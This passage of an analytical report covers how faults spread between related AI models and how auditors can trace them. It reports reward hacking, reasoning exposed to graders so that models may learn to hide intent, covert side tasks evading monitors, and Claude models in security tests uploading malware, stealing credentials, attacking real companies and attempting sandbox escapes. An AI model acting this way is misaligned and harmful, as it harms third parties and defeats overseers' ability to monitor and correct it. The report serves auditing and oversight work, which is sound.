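Later work has found limits to subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the original claims in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but the strength of the effect varied widely when they added new traits, a chess task and another model. One model showed almost no effect. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. In the models where they did find the effect, it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they could not check whether the GPT results also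 depended on LoRA.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. An auditor who tested the student without that prompt could easily have missed the trait.

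Other researchers have found transfer where the shared-origin theory does not predict it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what teacher and student shared and found that transfer did not require the same initial weights, training text, size or architecture, though it tested base models rather than finished assistants. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues passed biases between model families through a simple dataset of concise answers, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reconciles some of these results by showing that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can also occur between different models when the training questions cover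 a broad range of subjects.

Sharing base weights with A makes B more likely to pick up A's traits, but only if B is trained on text that A wrote or both are trained on text from a third model. The auditor should therefore ask where B's training data came from, even if the two models have different base weights.

### When reward code could read the reasoning

A training pipeline can also directly teach several models to cheat. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns during reinforcement learning to hard-code the results a test expects, and then does the same in real work. The company checks its tasks for such loopholes before training and has fixed many, but it knows it missed some. While training Mythos Preview, it saw some reward hacking of a kind it had seen in earlier runs. If several models practise on the same flawed task, each could learn the same trick.

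Another pipeline fault exposes a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, to the code that assigns rewards. Developers generally try to prevent this because a model that writes "I'll copy the answer file" and loses reward for it may learn to leave out the sentence and copy the file anyway. The fault does not cause the cheating, but it may make the cheating harder to detect for an auditor who relies on the reasoning text.

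Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that this separation had failed. A technical error in some training environments gave the reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score answers by how good they seem, so they may have rewarded reasoning that looked good. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview.

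The three sibling Claude models therefore shared a known fault in their training pipeline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes two exposures at Anthropic that had other causes. A separate technical error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The exposure in the older Claude Opus 4 seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid it at all. Someone who knew only that Opus 4 and Mythos Preview had both undergone this kind of training might have looked for a shared bug and found none.

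The cases may share a weakness in the process. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing it. If that is right, repairing the faulty environments would protect the next model only until another group made a similar error.

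Redwood Research also proposes a test for the fault. An engineer takes a sample of training episodes, changes only the reasoning text, and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code is reading the reasoning. Redwood thinks that even inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the 8% error. A sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. The chance is below 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which Redwood puts at less than 0.01% of samples.

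### Why shared exposure does not prove shared damage

Knowing that three models went through the same faulty training establishes that a shared fault exists, but not how much it changed any of them. In the probability model's notation, c is now 1 for the exposure, but a is still unknown.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Its test results are mixed. In SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning text, while earlier models succeeded in roughly none. In another test, an investigator tried to extract a password the model was supposed to protect. Opus 4.6 protected it better than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5, which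 performed about equally.

In secret-keeping, Mythos Preview resembled Opus 4.5, which Anthropic does not name among the models affected by the error, more than Opus 4.6, which was exposed as Mythos Preview was. If exposure were the main influence, we would expect the two exposed models to resemble each other. This isn't strong evidence that the exposure was harmless, because the models differ in many other ways. A comparison within Mythos Preview would be more informative, since the exposure affected only three kinds of task. If the error did damage, the model's reasoning should be less candid on an affected task such as office work than on an unaffected one such as software engineering, after allowing for how candid it normally is on each.

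OpenAI later found a similar fault. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically and found that, in some past training runs, the models that graded transcripts had been able to read the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected. Redwood's earlier post about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning text out of training. Before the scan, the lack of a known problem was only weak evidence that OpenAI had avoided it.

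To measure the damage, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a "monitorability score", which measures how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI then reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on that score. In separate experiments, it deliberately exposed models to reasoning-based grading. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the amounts tested were not enough to change the properties that OpenAI measured.

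Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the risk of deploying these models. He still worried about effects too small or specific for the tests to detect. For example, the model might have mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected GPT-5.4 Thinking episodes, and the grader might have marked it down only in those. That would be 1.5 episodes per 100,000 overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The effect on average grades would be too small to notice, but over a very long training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Its monitorability score could stay the same because its reasoning about everything else would be as clear as before. The reviewer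 estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened.

OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Applying the reassuring result from Instant to Thinking is the same kind of inference about siblings that an auditor makes after a clean result on A. The inference is reasonable to the extent that the two models had similar exposure, but the reviewer notes that different properties of reasoning may change at different speeds under the same pressure.

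Auditors could also blame the exposure for too much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main reason. He suspects other features of training, such as pressure on the reasoning text or the final answer carrying over to the other because the models tend to treat the two as much the same thing. If he is right, the Claude models could all have been through the same accident and all reveal less of their thinking, even though the accident explains little of why they do.

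### How a verbal habit reached the next model

Training pipelines also connect models of different generations, because developers train new models partly on text from old ones. Anthropic says that early in its training Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from earlier ones. The first models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit could in principle survive this way long after the developer removed the incentive that created it.

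*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a harmless example, in which OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the pattern grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked more closely and found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic.

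OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. An investigator who had stopped before this comparison would have thought the cause was limited to the Nerdy setting.

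The habit then appeared in GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded examples entered later training data and made the next model even more likely to use the words. The evidence for the faulty reward is strong because it compares outputs for the same task. The evidence that the training data passed the habit on is more circumstantial, because OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those words to see if the habit went away.

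Removing the source did not immediately remove the fault from its descendants. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and deleted the reward, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit. A developer that fixes a loophole in A's training should therefore check whether the next model's training data already includes A's transcripts. If some of those transcripts record successful cheating, the next model can learn to cheat from them even if it never encounters the original loophole.

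### Scaffolds that add a fault or hide one

OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins partly by adding an instruction to Codex, the scaffold in which the model works on code. The instruction discouraged creature words, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. The model's weights are the same with or without the instruction. A test through Codex with the instruction in place could therefore find fewer creature words than a test of the same model elsewhere.

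A scaffold can also introduce a fault. In the Terminal-Bench case described earlier, the software around the model covertly gave it files containing answers. Any sibling run in that scaffold would have received the same files, but it might have ignored them or solved some tasks without them. The case involved a single leaderboard entry, so it doesn't show how consistently a scaffold fault leads to cheating across siblings.

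Scaffolds and weights can also interact. In the wolf experiment, fine-tuning put the preference into the model, but most of it appeared only with a particular system prompt. Cheating could work the same way. Suppose A and B both learned in training to look for shortcuts, but only A's scaffold tells the model to pass the tests by any means. A may fail an audit while B passes, and B could begin to cheat as soon as a customer gives it similar instructions. A clean result on B therefore applies only to the scaffold the auditor used.

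### Server bugs across several models

The serving stack is the shared component that most easily affects models with little else in common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. The second was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes made very unlikely words probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or obvious errors in code. It affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs, and it sometimes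 excluded the most probable next word from the model's options. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5.

The evidence that the compiler bug affected other models was weaker. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page for customers, reported that one of the problems also affected Opus 3. The postmortem five days later said only that users' reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the compiler bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive attempts, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

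The bugs affected models on the same servers unequally. The compiler bug occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together), and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. The effects of the other two bugs depended heavily on where a customer used Claude. The configuration error did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have missed serious faults that someone using Anthropic's own service might have seen.

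Because the bugs overlapped, Anthropic received contradictory reports that did not point to any single cause. Sonnet 4 had two of these bugs and possibly the third. Comparing the symptoms of two siblings may therefore not show whether they share a fault.

Rare server faults also take many requests to detect. At a rate of 0.8%, an auditor would need about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Requests in the same conversation were not independent. The system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so ten long conversations would have been a much worse test than several hundred short ones.

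None of these bugs made Claude cheat. But a serving fault can lower a model's test score, or corrupt an answer so that the model seems to have ignored its instructions. An auditor might then blame the weights. Unlike a fault in the weights, a serving fault should disappear when someone runs the same weights on servers that work correctly.

### Telling a shared cause from a private one

To locate a fault, an auditor can change one component at a time and repeat the test that A failed. If A stops cheating in a different scaffold, the original scaffold contributed to the cheating, but the weights may have contributed too. The auditor should therefore also put B into A's original scaffold and see whether B starts cheating.

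An outsider can usually run the tests that compare finished products, but needs the developer's help with those that involve inspecting reward code, searching training data or retraining a model. In the table, "ancestor" means the most recent model that both A and B descend from.

| Shared component | Faults it tends to carry | Test for a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Memorised test questions, weaknesses to adversarial prompts, unwanted behaviour from pretraining | Run the failed test on the ancestor, if it can do the task, and on a sibling with different post-training. For memorisation, compare results on an old benchmark and one published after pretraining. |
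| Training tasks and reward code | Reward hacks, less candid reasoning | List which models used the suspect tasks or code. Change only the reasoning text and see whether the reward moves. Retrain without the fault and compare. |
| Training data written by other models | Verbal habits, preferences, copied shortcuts | Search both models' data for the behaviour and for text from the same source. Retrain without that text, because a search can miss hidden traits. |
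| Scaffold | Leaked answers, instructions that encourage or hide a behaviour | Run A in another scaffold and B in A's scaffold, with the same tasks. |
| Serving stack | Garbled or misrouted output, filters that change the answer | Send the same prompts to A on another platform and to B on the suspect one, in many separate conversations. |

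## After a finding on one model, what should be examined next?

Investigators need to know what A has in common with B, C and D before they can inspect it. The developer can look most of this up, but an outside auditor has to work it out from public documents, the models' answers or, if available, their weights.

### Finding out what the models share

Documents and code can reveal the most kinds of connection. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a tool in which an AI agent reads the reports, model descriptions and code for a release. The agent works out exactly which model or dataset each name refers to and records each dependency with the passage that supports it, then repeats the process for every model and dataset it has found. The researchers first tried this by hand, but after many hours on a single model they were still far from a complete list. General-purpose AI systems given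 the whole job in one prompt found at most 314 verified dependencies across the four releases, compared with ModSleuth's 1,060.

Some connections between models take several steps to trace. The main paper on DR Tulu, another Allen Institute model, says that OpenAI models generated its training data. An appendix mentions extra data from a system called ScholarQA, and ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor tracing a fault in that Claude model who read only the main paper would have no reason to check DR Tulu.

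In a wider count of 1,654 verified dependencies, only 28 were cases where one model's weights came from another's, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. These counts don't measure risk, since inheriting all of a model's weights probably matters more than using one dataset among hundreds. But an auditor who asked only about base weights would miss most of the ways a fault could pass between models.

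Nobody knows what share of the true dependencies ModSleuth misses, because no complete list exists to compare its results with. A developer can hide a dependency from the tool by not mentioning it. False links are less of a worry because a second model checked each link against the evidence. But both steps relied on Claude, so both could have made the same mistakes.

Weights are harder to misreport. Ogawa and colleagues linked the models in their family trees by how close their weights were, and recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. The trees had at most nine models, all fine-tuned with the same settings, so commercial families may be harder to reconstruct. Their probability-based method, described earlier, also indicates which model is the parent, because fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples and later descendants inherit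 the change. But when the researchers replaced the training examples with others of the same kind, the share of correctly identified parents fell from 74% to 56%.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They measured how widely the values in certain weight matrices vary at each layer of a model. The resulting patterns for these two models had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Their main comparison covered only twelve models, too few to establish how often unrelated models would match this closely. Models within the Qwen family had correlations as low as 0.4, so a low correlation doesn't show that two models have nothing in common.

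If the weights are secret, an auditor may have only the models' answers. Most tests that use answers are designed for a developer who suspects that someone else is using its model. *Stemma* (2026) and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) both assume that the tester has privileged access to one of the two models, but an outsider comparing two closed siblings has it for neither. Unlike the other methods described here, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers provable control of false positives. It tests whether a suspect model's text is statistically independent of another model's training run, using the fact that training examples leave a fainter trace the earlier a model saw them. But the tester needs the training examples in their original order, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

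A determined developer can also defeat many of these tests. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes and left the models useful to customers. *Stemma* explicitly assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. A provider might also answer some requests with a different model from the one it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to detect this using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider cannot pick them out, but the tester needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison.

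No lineage test can clear B completely. Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that the models used to filter data or judge answers often leave little or no trace in the weights. Two models could therefore appear unrelated even if both learned from the same faulty grader. The auditor should ask the developer to list the components each model uses and provide the training code and configuration files as evidence. The auditor should also use lineage tests to look for relationships missing from the list.

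### When to restrict a sibling

The thresholds for restricting B in the earlier examples follow from a general rule. If p is the probability that B cheats, H the harm it would do if it cheats and stays unrestricted, and K the cost of restricting it, restriction is worthwhile when

pH > K, or equivalently p > K/H

This assumes that restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e, the threshold rises to K/(eH). With K = 1 and H = 4, for example, the threshold is 25% if restriction prevents all of the harm and about 31% if it prevents 80%.

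Two siblings with the same p can call for different decisions. An agent that works unattended on customers' systems can do more harm than a chatbot built from the same weights, so a finding on A may justify restricting the agent but not the chatbot.

### Inspect the shared component or audit another model?

Suppose restricting a sibling causes a loss of 1 unit, and each unrestricted sibling that cheats causes a loss of 4. With the invented values used earlier, the finding on A has raised the probability of a shared fault to 52% and each sibling's probability of cheating to 44%. The expected loss from leaving all three siblings unrestricted is 3 × 0.44 × 4, or about 5.3. Restricting all three causes a loss of 3, so the developer should restrict them if it has to decide now.

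It may be able to inspect the shared component first. Suppose the inspection always gives the right answer. If it finds the fault, each sibling has an 80% chance of cheating, and the developer restricts all three at a cost of 3. If it rules the fault out, each sibling has a 5% chance of cheating. The developer can then leave all three in use, with an expected cost of 3 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.6. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

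0.523 × 3 + 0.477 × 0.6 ≈ 1.9

Auditing one more sibling, say C, would barely reduce the expected loss. If the audit has the same 60% sensitivity and 2% false-positive rate as the audit of A, it has a 72% chance of finding nothing. In that case, B and D would each still have a 33% chance of cheating, which is above the 25% threshold, so they would stay restricted. C's probability would fall to 24.5%, and the developer could release it at an expected loss of 0.98 instead of 1. Because the audit might instead produce a second finding, the average reduction is less than 0.02.

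The inspection is worth much more because its result can change the decision about all three models. The table compares the options and shows what happens if the new audits are more sensitive. The figures exclude the cost of the audits and inspection, and assume that audits miss cheating independently of one another.

| Next step | Expected cost, new audits 60% sensitive | Expected cost, new audits 90% sensitive |
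|---|---|---|
| Leave all three in use | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Restrict all three | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Audit one sibling, then decide about all three | 2.98 | 2.5 |
| Audit all three siblings, then decide | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Inspect the shared component, then decide | 1.9 | 1.9 |

At 90% sensitivity, auditing all three siblings is better than inspecting the shared component if the two options cost about the same. The audits can also catch a private fault in B, C or D, which inspecting the shared component would miss.

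The inspection saves about 1.1 compared with restricting all three, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more than that. It also has to be fairly reliable. If it finds an existing fault 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the expected cost rises from 1.9 to 2.2. If it finds the fault less than about 67% of the time, it saves nothing, because each sibling would still be above the 25% threshold after a search that finds nothing.

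Very harmful cheating can also make the inspection pointless. If the harm from each unrestricted cheat were 30 instead of 4, the threshold for restricting B would be about 3%. The developer should then restrict B even after ruling out a shared fault, because the 5% chance of a private fault exceeds that threshold.

The siblings could do harm while the developer waits for an inspection to finish. Suppose the costs above build up evenly over four weeks and the inspection takes one. Restricting all three models for that week costs 0.75, and the expected cost of the remaining three weeks is about 1.4, for a total of 2.1. Leaving them in use during the inspection would bring the total to 2.7. In this example, the developer should restrict the siblings immediately, start the inspection, and lift the restrictions if it finds no fault.

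### How other Claude models behaved in the same situation

Investigators can also recreate the situation in which A cheated and test its siblings in it. Anthropic did this in 2026 after four Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information.

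The incidents were similar, but the models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work.

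To find out what influenced each model, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from points partway through. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did, although an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of reruns of the original transcript and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the business was real. The rate fell to 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted. An auditor testing a sibling should therefore vary both how real the target looks and whether access is permitted, since varying only the first would have missed what influenced Opus 4.7.

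Anthropic then put other models into the same transcripts, just before the original model took a harmful step, and recorded what each did next. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time in the transcript from Mythos 5, but almost never in the transcript from the internal research model. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined roughly 75% to 85% of the time in each of the three transcripts tested. An auditor who had used only the Mythos 5 transcript would have thought Opus 5 was safer than Mythos 5.1. A serious weakness of this method is that each model was continuing from another model's actions, and for only one turn.

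The fuller replication let each model act from the beginning. An AI auditor created a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the tested model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A separate set of coding and data tasks required probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model.

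| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag task | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the outlier in the capture-the-flag task. Anthropic reports 150 runs, and if that means 150 per model, sampling error is about seven percentage points either way for rates near 30%. Most of the other models' rates are too close to rank. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than several older models. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, had one of the lower rates.

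The models rank differently in the second column. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst of its production models in every replication, but its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 made more escape attempts. Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts but took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a developer that had rerun only the sandbox tasks might have cleared it.

Anthropic doubts that the rates carry over to real use. The automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often customers give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A model that attacks what it correctly believes is a simulation might still refuse to attack a real company.

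The restriction rule is difficult to apply to a figure such as 33%, because that figure is the share of runs with a harmful action in a scenario designed to provoke one, not the probability that Mythos 5.1 would do harm when a customer uses it. The comparison between models is more informative because the same kind of auditor tested them all. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to judge the scenario to be simulated. They also acted harmfully less often in the runs where they did judge it simulated, so their lower rates of harm were not just a result of judging fewer scenarios to be simulated.

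Anthropic also recreated part of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, so the test could detect at least that kind of misbehaviour. Without this comparison, the eight models' results could have meant that the test was too weak to provoke an attack from any model.

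### What Anthropic found in the training

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, but the search was inconclusive. In a set of simulated scenarios scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. The tendency was therefore not new in Mythos 5, but the scores don't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more harmful than the older models in the capture-the-flag task.

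One contributing factor was the choice of training tasks. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish and stopping. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It later trained another version from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, using a wider set of such tasks. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

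The experiment is good evidence that these tasks reduce biased reasoning, because both versions started from the same weights. It is weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 stood out. The tasks were new at the time, so the older models had presumably trained without them too, yet they took far fewer harmful actions in the capture-the-flag scenario. The missing tasks therefore can't be treated as a cause specific to Mythos 5 that explains its behaviour and rules out the same problem in its siblings.

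The table omits Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5's closest sibling, which has the same underlying model with more safeguards. The obvious next step was to check whether those safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber classifiers on the transcripts of three of the incidents and found that they would have blocked all three almost immediately. The classifiers may have been reacting only to the instructions, which announced a hacking exercise, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without them. The classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. These results are reassuring about Fable 5 in hacking tasks, but less so about the ordinary coding work in the sandbox scenarios, where there might be less for a cyberattack filter to detect.

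Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Outsiders would need this access to repeat the replication or inspect a shared component. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the report is separate from the investigation of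 the hacking incidents, whose findings do not appear to have been published by then.

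## Can a shared logging or testing failure hide cheating by every sibling at once?

The calculations so far hold only if each audit misses cheating independently of the others, which isn't the case when the audits depend on the same records. If one logging system serves five models and does not record what they do with their tools, five auditors can read the logs carefully and all report no cheating. A shared mistake about how a test works can have the same effect. One such mistake, at a testing firm called Irregular, let models from at least three developers attack real systems in 2026, and the earliest known case went unnoticed for about seven months.

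### Why more audits of the same logs barely help

Reliability engineers know this problem from safety systems with back-up parts. Three pumps seem very safe if each fails independently, but one flood may disable all three. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple way to account for this, now known as the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of each part's failure probability comes from causes that disable every part at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect that part alone.

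The same model works for audits if "failure" means missing a breach. Suppose all five siblings cheat and each audit has a sensitivity of 0.6, so it misses the cheating 40% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.) If the misses are independent, all five audits miss with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose that 10% of the time the shared logs are blind, meaning that they hold no trace of the cheating. The chance that all five audits miss becomes

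0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.109

or about 11%, nearly all of it due to the logs.

Blind logs also lower each audit's overall sensitivity from 60% to 54%, but this explains almost none of the increase. Suppose the audits are slightly better when the logs work, so that overall sensitivity stays at 60%. The logs then account for 10 points of each audit's 40% chance of missing, which makes β 0.25, and all five audits would still miss together about 10.4% of the time. Two developers could therefore have equally sensitive individual audits, while one developer is ten times as likely as the other to miss a whole family of cheating models.

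The table shows how much clean results lower the probability that the siblings cheat in each case. It assumes a 10% chance beforehand that all the siblings cheat, a 90% chance that none does, and no false alarms.

| Clean audits so far | Chance that all cheat, independent audits | Chance that all cheat, shared logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
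| 5 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

With shared logs, no number of further audits can bring the probability below 1.1%, because logs that are blind to cheating give a clean result every time. Ten audits with shared logs lower the probability less than three independent audits do. Making the logs more reliable helps much more than adding audits. If the logs were blind only 1% of the time, five clean audits would lower the probability to 0.2%.

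Clean results are also weak evidence about whether the logs work. Five of them raise the probability that the logs can't record cheating only from 10% to 11%. A single confirmed finding of cheating in the logs would be more useful, because it would show that they can record at least that kind.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes a shared fault disables either every audit or none. A real logging fault might affect three models out of five, or hide one way of cheating and leave the others visible. Engineers have since developed versions that allow for partial failures, but these need more data, and little public evidence supports even the simple figure of 10%.

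### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for several leading AI developers, built the exercises behind the four Claude incidents described earlier. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the connection was open.

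The consequences were serious even though the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 stayed on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from its scanner to get further into the company's systems. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's web application.

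These attacks count as cheating under AISI's definition, because the real systems were outside the exercises' scope. They are less clearly cheating under a definition based on what the model was told, because the instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

Neither company's routine checks uncovered the problem. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face from one of its own test environments, which had no connection to Irregular. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its records two days later, and it found three incidents within a day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular told it about a similar incident on 29 July. Anthropic's search therefore led to a finding about OpenAI, another Irregular customer, in less than a week.

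### Which incidents shared the cause

Press accounts disagree about which developers' incidents came from Irregular's mistake. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) wrongly attributes to Irregular the OpenAI incident that had prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI (2026) describes the incident that did come from Irregular and says the two are separate. In Irregular's test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a misconfiguration let the model reach and exploit that website.

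Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such incidents on his weblog, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. Irregular's spokesperson attributed the incident to the problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Meta has not published a full incident report.

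Google's case is less certain. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular. According to Willison, Google had known since July but did not consider the break-ins worth disclosing, because the model did no harm and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. It is unclear from the available accounts why the model had internet access. Irregular's statement about a single underlying issue cannot settle this, because it came out in August, before Google's case was public.

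| Developer of the model | Who ran or built the test | How the model reached the internet | Irregular's mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes |
| OpenAI (disclosed 4 August) | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes |
| Meta | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes |
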